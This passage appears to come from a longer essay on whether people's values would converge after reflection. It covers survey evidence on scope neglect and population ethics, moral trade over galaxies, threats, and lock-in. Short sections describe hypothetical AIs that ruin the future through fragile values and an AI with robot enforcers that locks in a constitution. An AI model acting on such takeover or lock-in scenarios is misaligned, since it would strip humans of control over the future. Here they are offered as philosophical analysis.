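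Deliberative polls come closer to this. The organisers recruit a varied sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material, and bring them together for discussions with moderators and experts. In 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues gathered more than 500 registered American voters for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, including immigration and health care. A control group answered the same survey questions without taking part in the discussions. Democrats and Republicans who deliberated moved substantially closer together on many of the policies that had most divided them, and came to dislike each other less.

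Discussion moved liberals and conservatives further apart in an experiment that David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran in Colorado in 2005. They put people into small groups, each drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Participants gave their opinions privately before and after. Members of each group came to agree more among themselves, but the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

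Both results fit the idea that people tend to move towards those they talk to, or towards the arguments they hear from them. The 2019 weekend also had balanced material and moderators, so the mix of people may not be the only reason for the difference. But the contrast matters for CEV, in which people grow up further together. They may well end up closer if everyone talks to everyone, but if they choose their company, as people usually do, the same amount of reflection could produce several groups that are each more united and further from the others.

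Even the good result is limited evidence about idealised values, because much of the disagreement about immigration or health care may be about facts rather than values, as with euthanasia.

### Moral change across countries and centuries

Evidence on longer-term changes in values comes from the World Values Survey, which has been carried out around the world since 1981. Researchers often summarise its results on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put safety and economic security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and personal freedom. Forethought cites the survey's finding that countries tend to move towards secular and rational values as they industrialise, and towards self-expression values as they shift to a knowledge economy.

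Countries can move in the same direction without getting closer. If one country goes from 30 to 70 on a tolerance scale while another goes from 20 to 40, both have become more tolerant, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 30. Something like this seems to have happened between 1981 and 2022. In 2024, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev published an analysis of answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries over that period. They found that values had diverged overall, and most of all on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries pulled away from the rest. The others might catch up later, but these four decades of data don't show them doing so.

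The abolition of slavery looks like a clearer case of convergence, since slavery was legal in much of the world in 1750 and no country openly permits it now. Historians disagree about whether abolition was inevitable. Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many people in Britain had long disliked slavery without campaigning against it, and that the crisis over American independence gave them new reasons to prove their country's virtue. He thinks that with a different political history, there might have been no British antislavery movement at that time.

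Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as the Caribbean sugar economy declined and industry at home became more important. If he was right, economic growth might have ended slavery even without a moral campaign. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament abolished it in 1807. That makes it more likely that moral conviction mattered, but it doesn't show that the same conviction would have won if Britain had been weaker or its campaigners less lucky.

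Britain then pressed other countries to follow, so the number of countries that abolished slavery greatly overstates how many came to reject it independently. But enslaved people opposed slavery without any need for British persuasion. In 1791, those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began the revolt that led to the creation of Haiti. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Resistance like this gives some reason to think that slavery would have faced a serious challenge in almost any version of history, though it might have lasted much longer in some.

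MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss several explanations of why values have become more liberal, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What we should see in the past | What we should expect later |
|---|---|---|
| People have been discovering moral truths | Societies with little contact reach the same views, even at a cost to themselves | The trend continues and extends to those who can't protest |
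| Prosperity and technology favour liberal values | Values follow income and ways of working | The trend may stop or reverse when the economy changes |
| One wave of influence spread from a few powerful countries | Values follow the reach of those countries | Another power could start a different wave |
| Countries gain by conforming | Governments adopt the outward forms first | Agreement weakens when conformity stops paying |

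Jackson and Medvedev's study gives some support to more than one of these explanations. Countries with similar incomes have held similar values throughout the period, as the second explanation predicts. But geographic closeness has become a steadily better predictor of which countries share values, which suggests that neighbours influence each other or have similar histories. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, as we would expect if countries gain by appearing to conform. Forethought points out that this pretence would have looked bizarre 200 years ago.

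The idea of one wave is hard to test, because we can't rerun history. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had had the industrial revolution, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Someone who thinks prosperity is the cause can reply that a rich, industrial China would have become more individualistic anyway. But if liberal values spread because of their economic advantages, those advantages may disappear once machines do the work.

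A moral realist can accept all of this. Wealth may give people the time and safety to notice wrongs that were there all along. Her explanation and the economic one then predict much the same past, so the best test between them is cases where moral progress would bring no economic benefit and the victims can't demand it.

Farm animals are one such case, and their treatment has mostly got worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. Someone who thinks animals matter very little won't count this as a moral failure. Someone who does count it as one can still point out that many more people now object to it, as some of the students did after an article and an hour's discussion. But if animals' suffering matters a great deal and societies have been steadily following the moral truth, it is surprising that they built this industry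 in the century when they became richer, better educated and more liberal.

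## Evidence on how people value very large numbers

Someone who objects to factory farming may be no more troubled by 70 billion deaths a year than by seven billion. Psychologists call this scope neglect, the tendency to judge a problem without much regard to its size. Most people today show no interest in how many galaxies anyone uses, which could be due to scope neglect or could be a view they would keep after reflection.

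### Birds in oil ponds

In the best-known experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were about $80, $78 and $88. Each person saw only one number and may not have known whether it was large. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people were picturing a single bird with its feathers soaked in oil, whichever number they had read.

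Economists have argued about this result for decades, partly because money depended on it. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, officials wanted to use such surveys to set damages, and Exxon funded research that cast doubt on them. Richard Carson, an economist who had worked on Alaska's damage survey, pointed out that Desvousges's team had surveyed people in shopping malls and described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Anyone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen little difference. Carson also listed more than 30 surveys in which people did offer more for larger benefits.

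Even when people offer more to save more birds, their offers rise far less than in proportion to the number saved. But a household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds can't easily afford $8,000 to save 200,000, even if it thinks that would be a hundred times as good. Payments are therefore a poor measure of whether someone's concern grows in proportion to the number saved.

Some neglect of size looks like a plain mistake. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. They responded to the proportion and chose the option that saved five fewer people. The effect shrank when participants thought about the choice more carefully.

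### Extinction and near-extinction

Derek Parfit proposed a way to test how much people care about the future beyond those now alive. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted it for surveys in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and the researchers then asked whether the gap was bigger between the first two outcomes or the last two. Parfit expected most people to choose the first gap, but he chose the second because only extinction also ends everything humanity might have gone on to do.

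The researchers put the question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students, and gave different groups different versions. In one version, they asked participants to remember the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In another, they described a very long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless everyone died. Another version was about zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. The table gives the share who thought the second gap was bigger. The researchers describe these participants as finding extinction uniquely bad.

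| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

These percentages exclude participants who didn't rank the outcomes as expected (17% of the British participants and 34% of the students who read the plain version). The American result for sterility could also be due to chance.

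Schubert and colleagues think people who read the plain version focus on the victims, and near-extinction has almost as many victims as extinction. The reminder about the future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so many who read the plain version and didn't find it uniquely bad had probably not thought about the future at all. An idealisation procedure would correct that. But the reminder mentioned only the future, not the dead, and some participants may have taken it as a hint about the right answer. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, though they may have differed in other ways, such as education.

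Describing a wonderful future gives people a new fact to consider. In another of the team's surveys, 183 Americans on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse. Much of the disagreement about extinction may therefore be about what will happen rather than what matters.

None of the versions mentioned space, and it takes very little concern for the future to find extinction uniquely bad. If eight billion people are alive, the first gap is 6.4 billion deaths, and the second is 1.6 billion deaths plus the loss of the future. Anyone who thinks losing the future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths should therefore judge the second gap to be larger. Eight billion people a century on Earth for a million years would be 80 trillion lives, so a person could easily give that answer without wanting humanity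 to expand to other stars.

Almost a quarter of the British participants who answered still chose the first gap after reading about the wonderful future, and their answers are more informative. If that is their considered view, everything humanity might ever do matters less to them than 4.8 billion deaths now, and it is hard to see how they could care much about galaxies.

### Trying to change people's priorities

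Newer surveys suggest that simple arithmetic has little effect on what people think society should do about extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that about two-thirds of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. Most of the rest thought it would be neither good nor bad. Among Americans who considered the issue by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority, but another group ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

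The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it became the top priority. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower that threshold with 1,000 participants. They first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This was a reminder of how much worse the loss of all humanity would be, and this half's median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. But when dividing limited resources between preventing extinction and ordinary problems such as health care, they gave extinction no more priority than the other half did.

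In another experiment, some participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Most could then apply the method to practice cases, such as one about a volcano, but their priorities were the same as those of people who had not taken the lesson.

This makes it less likely that people rank extinction low because they forgot to multiply, though they may not have known how to apply a short lesson to such an unfamiliar problem. The low ranking is also only weak evidence that people don't care about future generations. A 5% chance of losing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so someone who cared only about people alive today could reasonably rank extinction above law and order. She might rank it lower because she doubts that governments would spend the money well,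 or because she sees homelessness every day.

### Adding happy people

Bostrom's argument for using the galaxies assumes that it is good to create happy people. Participants in two experiments by Caviola and colleagues agreed on average, although some philosophers think it is neutral and many have supposed that ordinary people do too. In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, then judged whether adding one more person made it better or worse. On a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better), the average rating was 5.1 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.1 for adding an extremely unhappy one. In another experiment, the average rating for adding a happy person was 5.6 when the world had been empty, but 4.7 when it already held 10 billion people.

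If people's preferences were linear, they would value an extra person equally in both worlds. The difference could mean that they think each new life adds less than the last, or that they care about the average, which one person changes much more when the population is small.

In a larger experiment, 789 Americans chose between two civilisations that would each last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. In one version everyone in both civilisations was equally happy, and in another everyone was equally unhappy. The researchers told participants that each civilisation had several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources or overpopulation, and excluded anyone who didn't accept this. Afterwards, all the participants compared civilisations whose members had neutral lives. In the table, numbers above 4 mean that people preferred the larger civilisation.

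| Sizes compared | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

On average, participants slightly preferred a billion happy people to ten billion. When asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, the median participant said 1.5 million, about the population of a large city.

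This is weaker evidence than it first appears that people would be content with very little of the universe, because participants seem mostly to have disliked very large civilisations as such. From the smallest comparison to the largest, support for the bigger civilisation fell by 1.41 points when its members were happy and by 1.17 when their lives were neutral. The fall in the neutral case can't be due to happiness losing its value, because there was no happiness. Numbness to large numbers doesn't seem to explain the results, since participants' dislike of the larger unhappy civilisation grew stronger as the numbers rose. Several participants wrote that they were worried about overcrowding, although the researchers had ruled it out.

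An idealised person wouldn't make that mistake, though she might still prefer a society small enough for its members to feel they belong. The question also left open whether other people lived elsewhere, and someone who wants each civilisation to have 1.5 million members could still want a trillion civilisations.

Individual answers varied widely around these averages. In an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, 46% of participants thought that many more than 10 billion people with excellent lives would be better than 10 billion, which is already more than today's population. Only 35% thought so when the lives were merely good.

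Caviola's team also tested whether thinking harder changed people's answers, by asking some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. Both groups compared 1,000 people at +100, the top of a happiness scale, with larger numbers of less happy people. One alternative was a billion people at +50, who would have 500,000 times as much happiness in total. On a scale where 4 meant equally good and higher numbers favoured the billion, the gut-reaction group averaged 2.9 and the reflective group 3.6.

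So reflection moved people towards caring about the total, but the average participant still did not prefer the billion. The number of less happy people still had little effect on those who reflected. They averaged 3.3 when the alternative was only 100,000 people at +50, so multiplying that population by 10,000 changed their average by about a quarter of a point. The instructions warned them not to follow their first reaction blindly, and some may have guessed that they were supposed to change their minds.

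### Creating new worlds

Few surveys have asked about settling space. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 60% said monitoring dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and 11% said the same of sending astronauts to Mars. These answers reflect what people want from a space agency's present budget, so they don't show what people would want done with galaxies that nobody else was using.

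The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* draws on another survey, in which people considered pushing a button to create a new world. On average, they required about 100 happy people for every unhappy one. If they applied that standard to space, they would rather leave a galaxy empty than settle it with a population that was 98% happy and 2% miserable. The Center, an advocacy group that prioritises reducing suffering, acknowledges that studies of space settlement itself would help.

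People set a much lower standard when judging a world than when deciding whether to create one. Caviola's team asked 474 Americans what share of people, or of each person's time, would have to be happy for a world to be better than nothing, if happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness felt like torture. The average answer was about 75%, or three happy people for each unhappy one. People may be more reluctant to cause misery than to approve of a world that contains some. Someone deciding whether to settle a galaxy faces the choice of whether to create such a world.

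### What people do with their money

Barnett thinks behaviour shows what people value more clearly than surveys do. He notes that people are having fewer children, that political debates are nearly always about people now alive, and that emissions keep rising despite decades of concern about the climate. He accepts that most people care somewhat about humanity's future, but thinks they don't care enough to override their interest in their own lives and families. He says it is speculative whether they would care more on reflection.

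Behaviour suggests that the concern is weak. But a couple who stop at one child because a second would be expensive may still be glad that other people have children, and might also be glad if happy people lived near distant stars, provided the couple had to give up nothing for it.

The very rich might show what people do when their own needs are met. In the Forethought essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the wealth of the world's billionaires at around $16 trillion. A return of 5% above inflation would bring in $800 billion a year, and they estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. They consider this weak evidence that much more wealth wouldn't greatly increase the share people spend on altruism.

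The wealth figure is consistent with Forbes magazine's 2025 list, which includes 3,028 billionaires worth $16.1 trillion in total. The figure for giving is harder to confirm, because nobody keeps a complete worldwide record, and the total depends on whether gifts to a donor's own foundation are counted when the foundation receives the money or when it gives the money away. If the true amount were half or double the estimate, the share would still be modest, at about 3% or 12.5%. The 5% return is an assumption, and billionaires' fortunes have recently grown faster than that.

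Annual giving may understate what billionaires will eventually give. Some plan to donate most of their money later or in their wills, and Bill Gates announced in 2025 that he would give away virtually all of his wealth by 2045. Many also hold their wealth as shares in companies they want to keep controlling.

Billionaires are also poor compared with someone who owns galaxies. The average billionaire on the Forbes list has about $5.3 billion, which would yield about $265 million a year at 5%, enough to support about 2,650 people at $100,000 each. The woman with the faint linear concern for others kept everything until she could support a million people, so she would give nothing at this level of wealth.

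It would be more useful to know whether people give a larger share as they get richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that wealth and the share given have very little correlation, and that in rich countries the correlation might be negative. This counts somewhat against the idea that people have a linear concern that would dominate once they were rich enough, although everyone in the comparison may still be far below that level of wealth. If people gave 6% at any level of wealth, that would still amount to 1.2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies.

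### Separating mistakes from values

Some of the survey answers can't be anyone's considered view. In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to compare a population of 4,000 people at happiness level +60 with one of 6,000 people at +40. Total happiness is the same in both, but only 47% of participants recognised this. Elsewhere, participants thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. Very few would still think so after noticing that every added person wished they had never been born.

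The preference for happier people over more people is more robust. People who worked out the totals correctly still preferred the smaller, happier population, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain it. Greater concern for people now alive also looks likely to survive reflection, since people can keep the future in mind and still love their parents more than strangers a million years from now.

It is less clear what would happen to the extra weight people give to suffering. When the researchers stipulated that happiness and unhappiness were mild and equally intense, the average participant still wanted about 60% happiness, though the most common answer was 51%. David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which commissioned two evaluations of the research, reports an objection from one evaluator, Stijn Bruers. The researchers had asked what share of people must be happy for a world to be good overall. If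 they had asked what share must be unhappy for it to be bad, participants might also have said 60%. That would mean they weighed happiness and unhappiness equally and considered anything near the middle neutral.

The second evaluator, who was anonymous, doubted that people have any real view about choices between whole populations, since they have never had to make such a choice, and objected that an average of conflicting moral positions may not be anybody's position. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

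A better experiment would measure each person's preferences separately and then test which corrections changed them. Suppose 3,000 people choose between a guarantee that happy people will settle one galaxy and a chance that they will settle ten, with no sacrifice by anyone alive. A person with a linear preference should accept any chance above 10%, while someone who thinks one galaxy is almost enough might demand 95%. The researchers would repeat the question with a thousand galaxies and with a million. Since some people just dislike gambling, they would also offer a choice between rescuing 1,000 strangers for certain and a chance of rescuing 10,000. If someone demands 40% for the strangers and 95% for the galaxies, a general dislike of gambling can't fully explain their answer about galaxies.

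The researchers would then randomly divide participants into three groups. The first would just answer again. The second would see their own answers side by side, with diagrams of the quantities, a reminder that nobody would be crowded, and a quiz to check their understanding. The third would get all this and the best arguments for and against caring about scale. Half of this group would hear the arguments for first, and the other half would hear the arguments against first. Six months later, everyone would answer again and say which of their earlier answers they now thought were mistakes.

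If the second group moved towards 10% and stayed there, their first answers were probably errors. If they passed the quiz and still demanded 95%, that would be good evidence that they valued the first galaxy far more than the tenth. If the third group's answers depended on which arguments came first, many participants would have had no settled preference about galaxies.

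## How differences in values turn into differences in outcome

Anna and Ben may both reflect carefully and still want different things. If they were neighbours in an ordinary town, neither would lose much by disagreeing, even about the meaning of life. But there is an argument that the same disagreement would be ruinous if either of them controlled the galaxies.

Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, builds his argument from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, meaning that a very powerful AI that lacked just one part of what people care about could create a future worth almost nothing. An AI that didn't share people's dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. One that didn't care about consciousness might build a busy civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

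The reasoning is that two standards can agree closely about familiar options and disagree about extreme ones. Suppose Anna judges parties by how much the guests laugh, and Ben by how much they enjoy themselves. They will agree about nearly every party they go to. But the party with the most laughter physically possible might be a room full of people on a drug that makes them laugh until they choke. The harder somebody searches for the party that scores highest on Anna's standard, and the more options they have, the less the winning party reflects Ben's.

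This reasoning applies to humans as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life inside a machine that supplied perfect experiences. Yudkowsky counts both among the mistakes that would ruin the future. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco that share a track as far as West Oakland, then end up on opposite sides of the map. A utilitarian and a religious believer agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they might do very different things with a galaxy.

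Someone who follows this argument to the end will trust nobody else with the future. She can't fully trust herself either, because a book, a love affair or even indigestion might change her values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks that a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips. But he says that anyone who makes the argument about AI must explain why it doesn't apply to other humans too. Convergence would explain it, but he calls it a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

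A lot depends on how quickly outcomes get worse as values diverge. If a galaxy run by Ben is 70% as good by Anna's standard as one she runs herself, she loses 30% of the value when he gets it, but if it is only 0.001% as good, she loses nearly all of it. Yudkowsky's examples suggest the lower figure, but each removes one value completely. The researcher Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith quotes, points out that a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet computer programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. People who grew up in the same species might likewise differ a little about many things without lacking anything essential.

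The argument could also tempt Anna to seek power for herself, but MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this might achieve little. In their example, she has a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if she had all the power. Spending her life multiplying her power by a hundred might raise that fraction to a millionth. They think she would do better to act on the possibility that humans, aliens and AI systems would broadly converge, because the future would then be worth much more to her and she could make a bigger difference to it.

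### Living among people with other values

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies that it need not be bad for you when the world gains people who don't share your values. If it always were, ordinary population growth would be bad for you. Yet it is doubtful that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with eight billion, even though each person's share of power would be ten times larger. Other people grow food, discover medicines and build houses, whatever they think about the meaning of life. The commenter accepts that this would change if the newcomers were warlike or formed a coalition against everyone else.

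Carlsmith thinks much of the danger depends on the assumption that one agent controls everything. Laws, rivals and elections keep people from gaining unlimited power, so people have never had to find out what their neighbours would do with it. But a balance of power isn't enough to make a future good. If one AI wanted only staples and another wanted only thumbtacks, they might share the universe peacefully and still leave nothing in it that anyone else cared about. People with better aims need enough power to protect those aims.

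The reply about population is more convincing for someone with satiable preferences. Among 80 billion people, each could still have more than 12 billion of the reachable stars, far more than the man who is content with 99 star systems could use. The woman with the linear preference would lose 90% of what she might have had in a world of eight billion, unless the newcomers wanted some of the same things. She gains from other people's work while there are still diseases to cure and ships to design, but once only the stars are left to divide, each extra claimant reduces her share.

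### Moral trade

People can often do better by trading than by dividing everything equally. A moral trade is an exchange that makes the world better by both parties' moral views. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling in return for Annie no longer dropping litter, both think the world has improved. Trade can also get a small group most of what it wants. A rich man who loves Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait might end up with most of them, despite owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most other collectors would rather have his money.

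Nardo applies this to the universe. One side has mundane values, which resources near Earth can satisfy, and the other has exotic values, which need distant galaxies. Let x be the share of near resources that goes to the exotic side, and y the share of distant resources that goes to it. The two sides' utilities are:

Mundane side: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

Exotic side: x + 100y

Each side cares 100 times as much about one kind of resource as about the other.

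| Division | x | y | Mundane side | Exotic side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of both kinds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Near to mundane, distant to exotic | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Distant to mundane, near to exotic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything to mundane | 0 | 0 | 101 | 0 |
| Everything to exotic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 101 |

Starting from equal shares, each side gains 49.5 points if the mundane side takes everything near Earth and the exotic side takes everything else. Either side would gain only one more point by conquering the other's share. Nash bargaining, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal, selects the same division. A rival rule that equalises proportional gains does too.

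The exotic side could gain from a deal even if it started out much weaker. Suppose it had only 1% of each kind of resource. With no deal, it would have 1.01 points and the mundane side would have 99.99. If the exotic side swapped its 1% of the near resources for all the distant ones, both sides would have 100. But the mundane side would gain only a hundredth of a point, so it might hold out for better terms. Nash bargaining from here would give the exotic side about 51% of the distant resources. That is far more than the 1% it started with, but the mundane side would keep nearly half of them because the exotic side started out weak.

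People could trade over more than location. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that some groups might want rocky planets to live on while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Groups might also differ in how soon they want goods and in how willing they are to gamble on a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. A minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them better, if good treatment cost little. Such deals often fail today because people can't trust each other or can't find a partner. Advanced AI might find the partners, work out the terms and enforce the contract.

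### When both sides want the same galaxies

Trade does much less for two people who each have a linear preference for the same resources. Suppose one believer wants every galaxy used to worship one god, and another wants them all used to worship a different god. If the first believer gets a share g of the galaxies, her utility is 100g and her rival's is 100(1 − g). The total is always 100, so any change that helps one of them hurts the other by the same amount.

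A small difference in values can leave people with a worse bargain than a large one. These two believers have more in common with each other than with a conservationist, but the conservationist might be easier to trade with. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who care about the same part of the world but disagree about what to do with it may have very little to offer each other. The same would apply to two utilitarians with slightly different theories of pleasure.

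Someone who wants as much bliss as possible and someone who cares mainly about wisdom could compromise by using the galaxies to create people who are both blissful and wise. If each thought such people were 80% as good as the kind she would have created by herself, sharing all the galaxies would give each of them 80% of the value she would get from having them all to herself, compared with 50% from taking half. If the figure were 40%, they would do better to divide the galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such compromises would usually work for linear views, because whatever produces the most value per star on one view is likely to be very specific.

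For people with linear preferences, the share they start with matters a lot. Suppose 1 in 100 of the people who want galaxies are altruists, as in the earlier illustration of MacAskill and Moorhouse's guess, and the contented majority sell their galaxies to buyers who are all equally rich. The altruists would end up with about 200 million of the 20 billion galaxies, only 1% of what they could have hoped for. They might also disagree about what to do with those galaxies.

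### The chance of a good division

Nardo estimates about a 5% chance that mundane values will get the resources near Earth and exotic values will get the rest. This figure is the product of four rough guesses.

| What has to happen | Nardo's guess |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when people divide the universe | 50% |
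| The two kinds of value still want different resources by then | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

Multiplying the figures gives 5.06%. This is correct only if each figure is the chance of its condition given that the earlier conditions hold, and Nardo calls the multiplication naive. In reply to a comment, Nardo put the chance at perhaps 5–10% and said that further thought could easily change this estimate.

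A market, bargaining, or a single ruler who had both kinds of value could produce the division. Nardo thinks even war might do it, because each side would fight hardest for what it wanted most. A reader replied that a real war would more likely end with the winner taking everything.

Before the division was complete, an AI with a strange linear goal could also compete for the distant galaxies and drive up their price, or aliens might reach many of them first. Nardo cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. That would be plenty for most mundane values, but at most 0.15% of the 20 billion within reach.

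The same reader objected that some people's ideal worlds are terrible by other people's standards. One person may think nature is full of unbearable suffering, while another thinks life in an environment managed by AI would be torture. Nardo answered that people who find suffering in nature unbearable usually care about suffering everywhere, so distant galaxies would matter far more to them than Earth. Nardo had no good answer for someone who cared only about ending suffering on Earth, but thought such people were rare. Disputes over holy places are more common. For example, no number of galaxies would settle the dispute between people who would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem and people who would mourn if anyone demolished the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

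A 5% chance of this division doesn't mean a 95% chance that people will be disappointed. If hardly anyone had exotic values, Nardo's second condition would fail, but nearly everyone could be satisfied with a few stars. The division could also go against people's idealised values, if those who kept only the near resources would have wanted galaxies after more reflection.

### Threats and concentrated power

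Bargaining can go badly if people make threats. In a trade, each side offers something the other wants, whereas someone making a threat commits to making the world worse by the other side's standards unless they get what they demand. Even a victim who gives in will probably be worse off than if the threatener had never existed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a small number of threats could do a lot of damage if carried out, though they say they haven't studied this closely. Many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones. If a galaxy of misery is 100 times as bad as a happy galaxy is good, misery in 1% of galaxies cancels out happiness in the other 99%. Threats that nobody carries out could matter too, because people with moral scruples may be less willing to make them and could lose most of what they own to people without such scruples.

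The next table shows whether MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade would lead to a future with most of its possible value. Their answer depends on which view of value is correct and on whether a small but significant share of resources goes to carrying out threats.

| View of value | Some threats carried out | No such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Has an upper limit, subtracts bad from good first, and doesn't weigh bad heavily | Likely | Likely |
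| Has an upper limit, and either weighs bad heavily or scores good and bad separately | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Has no upper limit | Uncertain at best | Unlikely, unless others want compatible things |

Preventing threats would therefore help on many views, but it wouldn't solve the problem for people with linear preferences who started with a small share.

Trade also helps a view only if someone with power holds it. If power ended up with ten people picked at random, there would be about a 1% chance that any of them held a particular view shared by one person in 1,000. Everyone else who held it, about eight million people, would have nothing to bargain with. And the ten wouldn't be random. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, suggests that people who seek absolute power are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator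 may also reflect less than other people, because he can ignore anyone who disagrees with him.

Democracy has a different weakness, because a majority could ban something it mildly dislikes even if a minority values it enormously. If 90% of voters mildly disliked digital people living in distant galaxies, they might forbid it everywhere, even though the other 10% would have given up all their claims near Earth to have it. In a market, the two groups would probably have made that trade. Voters may also choose a policy to show which group they belong to rather than because they have thought it through.

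### The timing of a bargain

The same people could reach very different agreements depending on when they bargain. The woman who gave away nearly all of a trillion units is an example. When she has only 100 units, she would give up 9,000 that would have gone to other people in a distant galaxy in exchange for one more to spend on herself. Once she has a million, her own needs matter so much less that she would want at least one unit for each one she gave up.

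A bargain made while most people are fairly poor therefore favours anyone who already cares about galaxies, because the others will give up their claims to galaxies for little in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if people wait until everybody is rich, many will have linear preferences too and be much harder to satisfy.

The early deal is good for both sides by their values at the time. But the woman may not have thought much about what she was selling. If she would have come to care about the galaxies after a century's reflection, she has sold them at a price her idealised self would have refused. A contract that let her buy some of them back later would protect her, but the buyer would pay less for galaxies he might have to return, and he couldn't safely do anything irreversible with them in the meantime.

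### Lock-in before reflection is finished

A bad bargain would matter less if people could correct it later. Lock-in is a state in which later people can no longer change some values or institutions. MacAskill thinks definitions like this are slightly too narrow, because they leave out the case of a ruler who could change course but never will. He prefers a definition by the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was unpredictable before then and only a much smaller range of outcomes is likely afterwards.

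MacAskill thinks lock-in could happen even though no empire or set of laws has lasted for ever. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. Rulers have lost control because they died, their successors had different ideas, new inventions upset their plans or rivals defeated them. He argues that technology could remove all of these causes.

A world government could give an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution and put it in charge of robot police and soldiers. It could store copies of the AI in many places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution meant. Other ways to preserve values don't need a world government. Rulers might live indefinitely. People might design their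 children, or the AI systems that succeed them, to share their values. A religious zealot could alter his own mind so that no evidence would make him doubt his beliefs.

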